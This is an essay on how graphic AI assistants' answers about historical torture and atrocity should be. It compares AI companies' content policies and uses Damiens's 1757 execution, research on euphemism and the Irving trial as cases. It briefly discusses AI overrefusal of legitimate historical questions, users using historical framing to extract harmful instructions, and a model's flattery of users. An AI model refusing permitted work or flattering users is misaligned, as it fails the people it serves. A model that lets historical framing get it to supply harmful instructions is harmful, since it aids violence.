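# How Much Graphic Detail AI Should Give About Historical Torture and Atrocity

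## The question, and the rules AI companies have published

Graphic detail in writing about torture, executions and massacres means specific description of injury, suffering or killing, rather than just a statement that it happened. Historians, teachers and journalists have long had to decide how much of it to include. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini face the same decision when asked about such events, and their developers have published relevant rules.

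Suppose a student asks one of these assistants how Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV of France, died on the scaffold in Paris in 1757. The assistant could refuse. It could soften the facts and write that Damiens suffered the severe public penalty then in force for attacking a king, which is true but tells the student almost nothing. It could state that executioners tortured him in front of a crowd and then used horses to pull his body apart. Or it could describe the scene at length, including the sounds and the smell. Refusing or softening may suit a student who is eleven years old or wants only a line for a timeline. A plain statement answers the question the student asked. A longer description may also be justified, because a punishment designed to horrify a crowd is arguably hard to understand from one sentence.

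### Assistants, developers and specifications

An assistant is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) that a company has trained further to hold a conversation. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, which is sometimes the right response. Overrefusal is declining a safe and legitimate request, and turning the student away would on most views be a clear case.

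People often use an AI model through a product, such as a homework helper or museum guide, built by a separate business or individual, here called a developer. Developers can write instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, and those instructions may determine how graphic an answer will be. The maker of an app for primary schools might tell the model to leave out injuries, while a legal-history archive might ask for every documented detail. The October 27, 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that a developer's instructions exist. A student who gets a vague answer therefore can't tell whether the vagueness came from the model or the app.

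A model specification is an AI company's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. A usage policy instead governs what customers may do with a model, and a customer who breaks it risks a warning or a closed account.

Neither kind of document is evidence of what models do. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company admitted the same about the edition that replaced it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their makers' specifications, describes significant gaps, including excessive flattery of users by OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update. Only testing can show how often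 models refuse questions about atrocities. The published rules are still worth reading closely because they record what the companies intend and where they have left their intentions undefined.

### How an assistant differs from a book or an exhibition

A historian of punishment chooses the level of detail once, for readers they can roughly picture, and the book's cover gives those readers some warning. A curator knows which room a visitor must walk through to reach the worst photographs. An AI assistant knows little about its reader beyond what is in the conversation. A child, a doctoral student and a survivor of torture could all ask the question about Damiens in the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that when a developer's program passes text to the model, the assistant cannot know whether there is a separate human user at all.

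An assistant also writes a new answer each time. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* explain that language models are probabilistic, so they keep producing new and different responses. Two classmates who type the same question may get accounts with different amounts of description, and no editor has read either account first. But the assistant can fit its answer to one person, as no textbook can, if that person has given it relevant information.

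The student's ability to ask follow-up questions probably matters most in deciding how much detail to include. A book has to contain everything its reader will get from it, but an assistant can give the plain facts first and let the student ask how long the execution took or what the witnesses recorded. A first answer can therefore leave out graphic detail with little loss. This is a much weaker reason for refusing to answer, since a refusal gives the student nothing on which to base a second question.

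Follow-up questions can also move by small steps from history to gore as entertainment, with no single message that marks the change. The context that justified the detail may disappear too. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. If a user mentions a dissertation on criminal law in the first message and asks about wounds forty messages later, the model may no longer have that first message.

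### OpenAI's rule on gore

OpenAI's October 2025 edition bans "extreme gore" along with erotica and scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex. The ban covers text, sound and images. It does not apply in science, history, news, art or "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". A clause that permits otherwise restricted content in certain settings is a context exception. The student's question easily fits this one because it is about history, and OpenAI also names educational settings in the sentence that introduces the rule.

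How firmly the rule binds depends on its place in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher one beats a lower one:

- Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can change them for a particular product or group of users; developers and users can't.
- Developer instructions come next, followed by those of users.
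- Guidelines are the weakest. Context alone can displace them, as when a request for a realistic pirate displaces the default against swearing.

The gore rule is a system rule, so neither the maker of a horror game nor a user can unlock extreme gore by instructing the model, though OpenAI can allow it. In a comment beside the rule, the company says that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. The exception is part of the rule, so a history student needs no special permission to benefit from it. It permits detail but doesn't require it, so the primary-school app's instruction to leave out injuries would still apply.

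OpenAI does not define "extreme gore". Elsewhere, the Spec relies heavily on examples to explain its rules, with one reply marked compliant and another marked a violation. The gore rule has two such examples, and both are about sex. In one, a user asks for an explicit story set on a train, and in the compliant reply the assistant says it won't be explicit and then tells a milder version. In the other, a user asks a factual question about intercourse, and the assistant explains the biology in the compliant reply, while a flat refusal is marked a violation.

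By analogy, refusing to explain how Damiens died would seem to violate the Spec too. The train story is also relevant, because the compliant reply is open about what it leaves out. But OpenAI gives no example of an answer about violence that has too much detail or too little.

The wording of the exception is also ambiguous. "Historical" might name a context in which sensitive content is always appropriate, in which case a lingering description of every wound would be allowed because the event is real and long past. Or the closing words, "where sensitive content is appropriate", might qualify the whole list, so that the model must still decide whether a particular historical context calls for gore. The Spec gives no standard for deciding this.

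### Text the user supplies, and extremist words

A separate root-level rule covers material the user already has. If the student pastes in an eighteenth-century account of the execution and asks the assistant to translate it, summarize it or correct its grammar, the assistant should comply even if the result would ordinarily be off limits. OpenAI reasons that transforming a text adds little risk when the user already has it and other tools could do the same job.

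The permission covers only what the user has provided. The assistant may not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, retrieve such content from a title or link, or repair instructions meant for harmful or illicit activities. It is a little odd that a student who has found the source can have all of it in English, however detailed, while a student who knows only the name depends on the model's judgment of what is appropriate.

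In the same passage, OpenAI states that its restrictions on sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, and that the assistant should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. This seems to conflict with the exception for historical context, though the two are compatible if that exception determines what counts as disallowed in the first place. A documented account of an execution would then not count as disallowed, while extreme gore outside any such context would remain disallowed even if the user said it was for research. OpenAI does not state this reading in the Spec, and a model that gave more weight to the "good cause" sentence could refuse historians.

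Accounts of massacres often need to quote the people who carried them out. Another root rule applies to such quotations: the assistant must not praise, endorse or aid violent extremism, but it may discuss it factually in news reporting, historical analysis or education. OpenAI's example is a request for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why such language does harm. The compliant reply quotes a line from a 1930s leaflet, identifies it as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes. The violating reply gives the same quotation with a remark that the slogan was common at the time. OpenAI allows the quotation and judges the answer by the framing around it. There is no equally specific guidance for descriptions of injury. The same method might not work there, since adding criticism before and after a page of needless detail about wounds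 would not make the detail necessary.

Procedural detail, meaning detail that would help someone carry out an act, falls under stricter limits. One of OpenAI's fixed principles is that its models should never facilitate torture, genocide or war crimes. A description of an execution by horses is unlikely to conflict with that principle, but an account of how a regime produced a poison might.

### What changed in October 2026

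All of this wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI replaced the document on October 29, 2026, and announced the new edition in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

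The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same, and judged the editions similar in philosophy and in practice. A reversal on historical violence is therefore unlikely, but the wording of the sentence about gore may have changed, so the rule is best cited with its 2025 date.

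Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarizes the advice as using such history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the current request. If the student had asked about the Paris courts for months, that could count as evidence that they want a historian's answer, though a record of distressing conversations might be evidence that they don't.

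In the new edition, OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. Softening an answer because the model guesses the reader will be upset looks like an example of this, although OpenAI wrote the passage about human agency in general. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One could make a similar complaint about the 2025 gore rule.

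### Readers under 18

Teenagers are the people most likely to ask about Damiens for homework, and OpenAI gives age as its example of why a system rule might vary from user to user. On December 18, 2025, the company added a section on users under 18 to the Model Spec. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a blog post for people who build safety filters, lists four ranked principles: put safety ahead of competing values, steer teenagers toward support in the real world, talk to teens like teens, and be open about what the assistant is. Alongside these principles, OpenAI introduced a classifier that predicts users' ages on consumer ChatGPT plans. The assistant still cannot see who is asking, and an adult whom the classifier mistakes for a teenager would get a teenager's answer.

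As GuardML lists them, the principles are general and concern conduct toward teenagers more than subject matter. They support different answers to a question about torture. Putting safety first could justify a gentler account of an execution, but it could hardly justify withholding material a school has assigned. Talking to teens like teens weighs against euphemisms suited to a small child.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, limits its own consumer services to people aged 18 and over. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for other products that they build, on the ground that they control the design and know the users. Developers who serve minors must follow additional guidelines. Google's rule on violence in its guidelines for the Gemini app does not distinguish by age.

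### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. Anthropic's approach would probably leave the level of detail mainly to the model's judgment of the reader and the purpose.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use the company's products to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence or gore, or to celebrate the suffering of individuals. Both prohibitions appear under the heading of cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version on October 8, to take effect on November 12, and described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

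Anthropic includes no exception for history in this clause, though elsewhere in the policy it exempts authorized security research from the section on computer networks and journalism from the section on surveillance. The violence clause probably does not need one, because its verbs describe an attitude to violence rather than the amount of violence in a text. A student who asks how Damiens died is not promoting violence, but an answer that admired the executioners' skill would glorify it, even if the answer were short and nearly bloodless. "Trivialize" could even apply to softened accounts, since calling a slow killing a "harsh penalty" makes light of it in a way, though Anthropic was more likely thinking of mockery.

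An earlier version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect in June of that year. It forbade users to "generate violent or gory content that is inspired by real acts of violence", and also to "depict" graphic violence. Taken literally, this ruled out a good part of written history and treated real violence with more suspicion than invented violence. The phrase "inspired by" suggests that the rule was perhaps meant for fiction about real murders. The current policy drops the phrase about real acts and, in this clause, the verb "depict". At least on paper, this considerably loosens the rules for anyone with a question about the past.

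### Google's guidelines, and how much the exceptions allow

Google says Gemini should not describe or depict "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", and gives "excessive blood, gore, or injuries" as one example. After listing all its restricted categories, Google adds a general qualification that context matters and that it considers several factors, including educational, documentary, artistic or scientific applications.

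Detail is "gratuitous" or "excessive" only in relation to some purpose, so a documented detail that the account needs is neither. "Shocking" has no such limit. The execution of Damiens is shocking however plainly it is described, and a model that applied the word literally would have to avoid the subject. Only Google's sentence about context prevents that, and it is weaker than OpenAI's exception. OpenAI lists settings in which the restriction does not apply, while Google promises only to consider the setting along with other things. Google's list does not mention history by name, although a student's question would count as educational.

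The three companies agree that purpose and setting can make violent content acceptable. OpenAI states this as an explicit exception, Google treats it as a factor to weigh, and Anthropic's policy implies it through its choice of verbs. All three also forbid help with committing violence. None of them states how much detail a historical purpose allows, such as two sentences on the execution or two pages, or whether a survivor's testimony may include more detail than the model's own narration.

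Companies have reasonable grounds for leaving the amount of graphic detail open. Google points to the limitless ways people can use Gemini, and any fixed amount would be wrong for some users. A limit on length or on the number of injuries would not solve the problem either, since one invented sensory detail can be worse than a page of court records. Yet OpenAI's reason for including defaults in the Spec is also a reason to say more about graphic detail. The company writes that a model could in theory derive the right behavior from higher principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes its behavior less predictable. OpenAI still leaves the model to work out for itself how much graphic detail to give. A default could be a starting level that context moves up or down, as in OpenAI's approach to swearing, rather than a fixed number.

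The rules on violence also set only an upper limit, through the words "extreme", "excessive" and "glorify". None of the companies sets a minimum level of detail for an informative answer about an atrocity. OpenAI's examples discourage outright refusal, but an assistant could tell the student only that the penalty was severe and public, without mentioning the torture or the horses, and not break any of these rules.

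## Kinds of graphic detail

Graphic detail depends on how an event is described, not on how terrible it was. "The soldiers killed everyone in the village, including the infants" reports one of the worst things people do with almost no description, while a thriller may spend two pages on one broken finger. A model that doesn't distinguish the event from its description will treat any question about a massacre as a request for gore.

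### Detail and impact

Officials who classify films and magazines have had to define this distinction. The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Publications 2005* (2005) are especially useful because they cover text as well as pictures and include a glossary. The glossary defines detail as "the amount of verbal or visual information in the representation of a subject" and impact as "the strength of the effect on the reader/viewer".

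Readers can compare the detail in two passages by looking at the words, but impact depends partly on who is reading. The sentence about the village may therefore have great impact with very little detail. The Australian classifiers treat detail as one of several causes of impact, along with emphasis, tone, frequency and context. Ireland's film classification office, IFCO (2025), similarly separates the themes a work explores from how the work approaches them.

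The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* (2012) rank impact in six steps, from "very mild" to "very high". Greater detail, length, repetition or realism may raise a scene's impact, and a spoken reference may have less impact than an image of the same thing. The rules for publications allow more detail in written descriptions than in pictures, provided the impact stays the same. These are working rules for a classification board, and neither document cites experiments to support them. They suggest that an assistant answering in text can include more detail than a film-maker.

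The 2005 definitions come from a version of the guidelines that the Australian Government replaced in March 2008. The guidelines remain in force, and a factsheet from Australian Classification (2025) quotes them.

For adult themes in publications open to all ages, the Australian Government advises that "the stronger the theme, the more discreet the treatment", where "discreet" means with little or no detail. This rule is reasonable for a magazine in a newsagent's, but it would work badly for history, because an assistant that followed it would describe a burglary in more detail than a genocide. Australian classifiers must also consider a publication's educational merit, which lets them allow more detail, and an assistant would need a similar exception.

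### Five kinds of detail

The amount of detail in a passage doesn't show what the detail is for. Two passages of equal length about the same killing can serve quite different purposes, so this section distinguishes five kinds of detail. Most of the examples below come from documents about public executions in eighteenth-century France, which the French philosopher Michel Foucault quotes in *Discipline and Punish*.

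Evidential detail helps show that an event happened as the account claims. The court that condemned Damiens ordered four horses to pull him apart. The *Gazette d'Amsterdam*, a newspaper, and Bouton, an officer of the watch who was present, both report that the executioners needed six horses and then had to cut him. Neither could have copied that from the court's order, although the newspaper may have relied on some of the same witnesses.

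Explanatory detail shows why people chose a method and what they meant it to do. In 1772 a court sentenced a servant in Cambrai who had killed her mistress. It ordered the executioner to seat the servant in the chair where her mistress had been sitting and to strike her with the cleaver used in the killing. A reader who knows about the chair and the cleaver can see that the punishment was not only cruel but also a public re-enactment of the crime, which is how Foucault interprets such sentences.

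Experiential detail describes what victims felt and said. Damiens told the executioners not to swear, said he did not think ill of them, and asked a priest to pray for him at the next mass. Details like these show the victim as a person, which a list of injuries does not. A witness can report words directly but has to infer feelings, so Bouton's remark that the cords caused "indescribable pain" is an inference, though almost certainly correct.

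Sensory detail consists of sights, sounds and smells that add no fact. Bouton mentions that the executioner had rolled up his sleeves, and he compares Damiens's cries to those of the damned in hell. The reader already knows that Damiens cried out, so the comparison only makes the cries easier to imagine.

Procedural detail is detail that would help someone carry out the act. Bouton gives an example when he explains how the executioners changed the direction of the horses after their first attempts failed, though hardly anyone today could use this information.

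The same words can be a different kind of detail for different readers. Foucault argues that spectators searched a condemned man's cries, prayers and curses for signs of what awaited him after death. That may be why the *Gazette* reported that Damiens, "always a great swearer", did not blaspheme. Bouton's comparison with the damned is therefore explanatory for a historian of religion, because it records how a witness understood the sounds. For a student writing a paragraph on royal justice, it is mostly atmosphere. A model can't sort details with a list of forbidden words, because the kind of detail also depends on what the reader is trying to find out.

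### A scale from 0 to 4

The five kinds classify details by what they do, while the scale below, devised for this reference, ranks answers by how graphic they are. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

| Level | What the answer does | An answer about Damiens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | The assistant says that it can't discuss torture. |
| 1 | Uses a euphemism | "Damiens faced the full severity of the law for his attack on the king." |
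| 2 | States plainly what people did | "Executioners tortured Damiens in front of a crowd, used horses to pull his body apart and burned the remains." |
| 3 | Gives documented particulars | "The court ordered executioners to tear his flesh with red-hot pincers, pour molten lead and boiling oil on the wounds and harness four horses to his limbs. Six horses failed to pull him apart, and the executioners had to use knives." |
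| 4 | Adds sensory elaboration | "At each torment he cried out like the damned in hell, and from time to time he raised his head and looked at his own body." |

Graphic detail begins in a small way at level 2, since saying that horses pulled a man apart already describes the killing. A level 1 answer does not tell the reader what physically happened to Damiens. An answer reaches level 3 when it contains details that can be checked against a source. The line between levels 3 and 4 is less sharp, but a practical test is whether deleting a phrase would deprive the reader of a fact. Deleting the mention of the pincers would, while deleting the comparison with hell would do so only for the historian of religion.

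Real texts mix levels of detail. *The Sentence against Damiens (1757)*, on the teaching website Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, gives an English version of the court's order in which Damiens's "breasts, arms, thighs, and legs will be tortured". In the same passage of Alan Sheridan's English translation of Foucault's book, red-hot pincers tear the flesh. Both cite the same French collection of trial documents. The website's version then names the lead, oil, pitch and wax as openly as Sheridan's. The vague verb "tortured" therefore puts one clause at level 2 in a text that is otherwise at level 3, and a student who read only that version would not learn about the pincers.

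The scale also leaves out tone. A reviewer of Foucault's book in The New York Review of Books summarizes the execution with nearly all the details of a level 3 answer, but jokes that molten lead "salved" the wounds and that "helpful butchers" assisted the horses. That may be acceptable in an essay, but the same description would sound callous in an assistant's reply to a student.

The levels also don't measure the quality of an answer, because different readers need different amounts of detail. Level 4 may suit a novel about the crowd in the square, since its readers have chosen to imagine being there. Level 2 may be too much for a six-year-old who has come across the name, and a parent might reasonably prefer level 1. Level 1 is inadequate for the secondary school student. A translator working on Bouton's account needs everything Bouton wrote, including the detail about the rolled-up sleeves.

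### What Foucault gained from the execution

*Discipline and Punish*, first published in French in 1975, opens with about three pages on the death of Damiens. Foucault quotes the sentence, the newspaper and Bouton at length, mostly at level 3 and sometimes at level 4, with almost no comment. He then quotes the rules that Léon Faucher drew up some eighty years later for a house of young prisoners in Paris. The prisoners get up to a drum-roll, work nine hours a day and have two hours of instruction. Foucault says only afterwards that each document represents a style of punishment, and that he wants to explain why torture as a public spectacle disappeared in the years between them.

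David Garland (2014), in *What is a "history of the present"?*, observes that Foucault often opens his books by setting the problem with a striking historical contrast that makes modern ideas look less natural. An early reviewer, using the book's French title, *Surveiller et Punir*, describes the contrast as between two techniques of punishment. That reading helps explain why the details matter. They show that the court assigned a torment to each part of a man's body, much as Faucher assigned a task to each part of a prisoner's day. If Foucault had written only that the state once tortured people and later locked them up, readers would have seen a decline in cruelty and missed the planning common to both.

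Foucault later uses some of these details as evidence. He cites the burning of Damiens's right hand, together with the knife it had held, to show that punishments of the period referred to the crime. He also argues that a public execution displayed the king's power through deliberate excess. Damiens had only slightly wounded Louis XV, so readers need to know roughly how the court punished him to understand the excess. This is a good argument for level 3, but a weaker one for including every line Foucault quotes. His case seems to lose nothing without Bouton's comparison of the wounds to a large coin.

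The opening also has a drawback, because one vivid case doesn't show how common such punishments were. *A tale of two regicides* (Mooney, 2014) compares Damiens with Margaret Nicholson, who attacked George III of Britain later in the century. Both had worked for years as domestic servants, made relatively minor attacks and were diagnosed as mad. Nicholson was confined for the rest of her life in Bethlem, a hospital for the insane. A reader who assumed that Damiens's punishment was typical of how eighteenth-century monarchies treated such attackers would be wrong about Nicholson.

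Lorris Chevalier (2025) also thinks the popular image of medieval justice owes too much to the political spectacles Foucault described. In the records of the Parlement of Paris, France's highest court of appeal, he reports that only four of nearly two hundred criminal cases between 1387 and 1400 ended in capital punishment. Although those figures can't show how often courts ordered executions in 1757, they do show how far a few famous executions can mislead people about a whole system. An assistant that describes Damiens's death at level 3 could add that France reserved this penalty for people who attacked the king, which would make the answer more accurate without making it more graphic.

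The *New York Review* critic objects that Foucault's book as a whole is "Whig history in reverse". Whig history describes steady progress toward present freedom, and the critic thinks Foucault describes a steady loss. The critic is objecting mainly to the later chapters, but a reader shaken by the first pages may accept the book's thesis more readily than the evidence warrants. A vivid answer from an assistant could have the same effect.

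### Procedural detail and the risk of misuse

Procedural detail needs separate treatment because how dangerous it is has little to do with how graphic it is. A dry list of quantities might upset nobody and still help a poisoner, who might learn nothing useful from a harrowing page about a poisoning.

The Australian rules reflect this difference. Under the Australian Government's publication guidelines, classifiers refuse very detailed accounts of real violence if those accounts are gratuitous (roughly, if nothing in the work justifies them), exploitative or offensive. They also refuse "detailed instruction" in matters of crime or violence, with no such condition. The film guidelines make the same distinction. A serious purpose can therefore justify a description much more easily than it can justify instructions.

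Answering most questions about historical cruelty carries little risk of helping someone commit violence. Beating, burning, stabbing and starving people took no special knowledge, and any large library describes them. The perpetrators relied on power over their victims, through soldiers, prisons, or a court that could order a man's death. Damiens's executioners had a written sentence, specially made tools and an official to consult, and the horses still could not do what the court had ordered. Someone who reads about it today gains almost no ability to harm anyone, so refusing to answer a student's question would deprive the student of the information without preventing any violence.

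This argument holds only if the act needed little expertise and the information is easy to find. The first condition fails most clearly for chemical and biological weapons, explosives and some poisons, where not knowing how to make them is a large part of what stops people from using them. Availability is also a matter of degree. Even if every fragment is already in a library, a capable assistant could combine fragments from old reports into a single corrected and ordered account, which would be more useful and may not be available elsewhere.

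Simple methods can be dangerous too, because some ways of killing need no accomplice or special equipment, and a reader at risk of suicide could copy one from a precise account of an execution. Methods of torture that leave no marks are a harder case. A torturer would want to know how they work, but so might a doctor who examines survivors or a lawyer trying to prove that torture took place. An AI can often help the doctor and the lawyer by describing the effects on the victim, including delayed ones, without explaining how to apply the method.

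People have used historical framing to seek harmful instructions from AI models, so a model should judge whether the detail itself would help someone commit the act, whatever period the user asks about. When it would, the model can usually still answer the historical question in full. For example, a student asking about a gas attack can learn who ordered it, what the gas did to people and how many died, none of which requires explaining the chemistry.

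## Detail as evidence, and the problem of false detail

The case for describing atrocities exactly has four premises:

1. People who ask what happened have a claim to the facts.
2. General words do not convey how severe the violence was.
3. Euphemisms lead readers to judge violence less harshly.
4. Courts rely on particulars, and deniers attack them.

All four are at least partly right, but they support different amounts of detail. They also depend on the details being true, and some of the most famous details of historical cruelty are false.

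### The claim to know

International human rights law contains a version of the first premise. United Nations bodies recognize a right to the truth about gross violations such as torture. That right belongs mainly to victims and their families and binds states, so a student asking about Damiens has no such right against an AI company. The student has a more modest claim, that someone who asks how a man died should get an answer. The claim is strongest when somebody has an interest in hiding the facts, as critics said Japan's education ministry had when it pressed textbook authors to tone down accounts of wartime atrocities.

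The premise counts against a level 1 answer to a question about how someone died, but it gives little reason to go beyond level 2, because a claim to an answer doesn't extend to everything on record.

### General words and severity

General words are vague about severity because they cover so much. "Executed" includes the hanging of ordinary thieves by French courts in the 1750s, and "torture" can mean red-hot pincers or a week without sleep. Readers who have only the general word must guess, and they may well guess too low. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren et al., 2011) reports four experiments on interrogation tactics. People feeling a mild version of the pain a tactic causes were more likely to call it torture than people who felt no pain.

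The researchers changed what people felt rather than what they read, so the experiments can't show that a fuller description would correct people's guesses about pain. If people have to feel pain to judge it well, a page of description may not help much more than a sentence.

Details can also distract readers from the severity of an event. A reader may learn less about a massacre from a long account of one death than from the plain statement that soldiers killed four hundred people in a morning.

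### Euphemism in politics and administration

*Politics and the English Language* (Orwell, 1946), the best-known attack on euphemism, spells out what "pacification" meant: bombing villages, driving out the inhabitants, machine-gunning the cattle and burning the huts. Orwell thought politicians needed such words "to name things without calling up mental pictures of them". If he was right, a level 1 answer can help the perpetrators even when the writer only means to be tactful. But he relied on examples and gave no evidence about how euphemism affects readers.

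The Nazi state's paperwork fits his description closely. *Nazi-Deutsch*, an encyclopedia entry by Robinson and Berenbaum, lists "evacuation" and "resettlement" as names for deportation to the death camps. The usual term for the killing itself was "special treatment" (*Sonderbehandlung*), and daily reports at Auschwitz counted the people gassed there under the initials "sb".

*"Special treatment" (Sonderbehandlung)*, a page on PHDN, a website that counters Holocaust denial, cites Nazi documents showing that the term meant killing, though deniers claim it meant something harmless. In September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, a senior SS leader, explained the term to Gestapo offices as ruthless elimination, "namely by execution". A 1942 order from Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, specified hanging. The statistician Richard Korherr later used the term in a secret report on the murder of the Jews,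 and Himmler's assistant told him to write instead about transporting Jews through the camps. An AI model that translates such a document word for word, without explaining the term, keeps the killing hidden from a new reader.

Euphemisms probably don't deceive people who already know the facts. In a passage that PHDN reproduces, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton writes that Nazi doctors did not believe the official words and knew that the regime was killing the Jews. Himmler's instruction to Korherr suggests that a euphemism also stops concealing the facts once enough people understand it. But a student who reads "special treatment" for the first time lacks this knowledge and can be deceived.

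### Experiments on euphemism

Experiments mostly support the claim that wording shifts moral judgment. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) summarizes five experiments by Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, each with between 293 and 1,223 participants. Participants read the same description of how interrogators treated terrorism suspects, under a headline that called the treatment either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". Both liberals and conservatives reacted more negatively to "torture". In the fifth experiment, "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation" had much the same effect as "enhanced interrogation".

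That last result complicates the argument, because the word "torture" may raise people's disapproval while the euphemism may not lower it. "Torture" is a legal and moral verdict as well as a description, so someone who disputes the verdict could say that the word biases readers too. One reply is that even plain "interrogation" is a euphemism for some of what interrogators do. An assistant can avoid much of this dispute by saying what the interrogators did and then what courts or investigators have called it.

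*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) tested more words in four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants rated an action more favorably when its description used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", instead of a disagreeable one, such as "torture". *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) explains that some participants in the fourth study also received factual information about the events, which reduced the influence of the wording but did not remove it. Participants also judged both kinds of description to be largely truthful, so readers of a softened answer may not notice the softening. However, the actions were fictional and described by an unnamed speaker, and people may be more wary of a source they know.

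Explaining a euphemism afterwards may not fully undo its effect. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports studies of bribery and fraud, with 3,081 participants in total, in which euphemisms made the offenses seem less severe and reduced the wish to punish. Prompting participants to translate the euphemism back into direct language weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

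The choice of a single word seems to have a modest effect. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026), 38 people rated everyday wrongs on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 when the description used a euphemism and 4.09 when it used a direct word.

Utych (2021), in *Human or not?*, found that leaving out a fact can matter more than renaming it. He asked 288 students at an American university how far they agreed with statements about war, on a seven-point scale:

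- One statement said the United States should do "whatever it takes" to capture al-Qaeda leaders. Average agreement was 4.59, but it was 3.62 among students whose version added "even if this leads to the death of civilians".
- Replacing "killing of foreign civilians" with "elimination of non-combatant targets" reduced support for avoiding such deaths by about 0.3 points after adjustment for the students' politics, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.
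- Replacing "civilian casualties" with "collateral damage" made no difference to opinions, possibly because people already knew what the phrase meant.

The comparison is imperfect because the longer statement about al-Qaeda also included a trade-off for students to accept. Still, an assistant that avoids every euphemism but omits the killing has probably softened the account more than one that uses a stale phrase for the dead. That omission is a particular risk when an assistant summarizes long testimony.

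None of these experiments used a historical atrocity or compared a plain statement of violence with a more graphic one. They are good evidence for choosing level 2 over level 1, but they don't show that readers need level 3 or 4.

### The Irving trial

David Irving's libel case against Deborah Lipstadt is probably the best example of specific details deciding an argument about an atrocity. Lipstadt, an American historian, had described Irving, a British writer on the Second World War, as a Holocaust denier. Irving sued her and Penguin Books in London, where the law required the defendants to prove her statements true. According to *Irving V. Lipstadt*, an encyclopedia entry, the trial opened in January 2000 before a judge, Charles Gray, without a jury. Expert witnesses dominated it, and the defense called no survivors because it did not consider the Holocaust to be on trial.

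Much of the argument about Auschwitz concerned one underground room, morgue 1 of crematorium 2. Irving said that researchers who photographed the underside of its collapsed roof had found no vents. He contended that this "blows holes in the whole gas chambers story", the Jewish Journal reported. Robert Jan van Pelt, a professor of architecture, assessed Irving's statements about the gas chambers for the court in *The Van Pelt Report*. The defense also confronted Irving with traces of cyanide from a ventilator grating. He attributed them to fumigation, according to History News Network's *David Irving*.

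Gray found the plans particularly strong evidence because the architects had redesigned the building. He concluded in *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt* (Irving Trial Archive) that the morgue was meant for gassing people "who had been able to walk downstairs". He also noted that Irving had shifted his emphasis from the cyanide to the roof late in the trial. In Gray's view, no "objective, fair-minded historian" could seriously question that the Nazis ran gas chambers at Auschwitz and killed hundreds of thousands of Jews in them.

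Gray ruled for Lipstadt and Penguin in April 2000. He says in the opening of the judgment, published by HDOT, a website that documents the case, that it was not his role to find what did and did not occur under the Nazi regime. He had to judge Irving's conduct as a historian in light of the evidence. The technical details were decisive for the part of the case about Auschwitz, while other parts concerned subjects such as Irving's treatment of Hitler and the bombing of Dresden.

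Hardly any of these particulars were graphic. A staircase, a roof and a chemical residue help to establish mass murder without any description of injuries. The trial therefore supports the use of exact detail more than graphic detail. If someone asks an assistant whether the gas chambers existed, it should probably say more about the plans and the residue than about the victims' last minutes. The two kinds of detail are harder to separate in testimony. Prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria described the killing and the building together, and historians have checked their accounts against the plans.

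Specific details also give deniers more to attack. Irving treated one disputed feature of a ruined roof as if it could refute all the other evidence. An AI can reduce this risk by explaining that the conclusion rests on several independent kinds of evidence.

### Friedländer's question

Historians had already debated whether accurate facts are enough to make an account truthful. The theorist Hayden White had argued that historians can tell the same events as different kinds of story, and that the facts alone do not determine which kind is right. The historian Saul Friedländer asked whether the Holocaust limits this freedom in *Probing the Limits of Representation* (1992), which he edited after a 1990 conference on the subject. He thought historians could represent and interpret the Holocaust like other events, but that some representations go beyond a limit nobody has managed to define.

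An account can get every detail right and still mislead, for instance by making the killing seem orderly and easily explained. Saul Friedländer's *The Years of Extermination* (2007) sets victims' diaries beside the history of policy and administration. Friedländer wrote that historical knowledge tends to tame the reader's disbelief, and that he wanted to preserve that disbelief.

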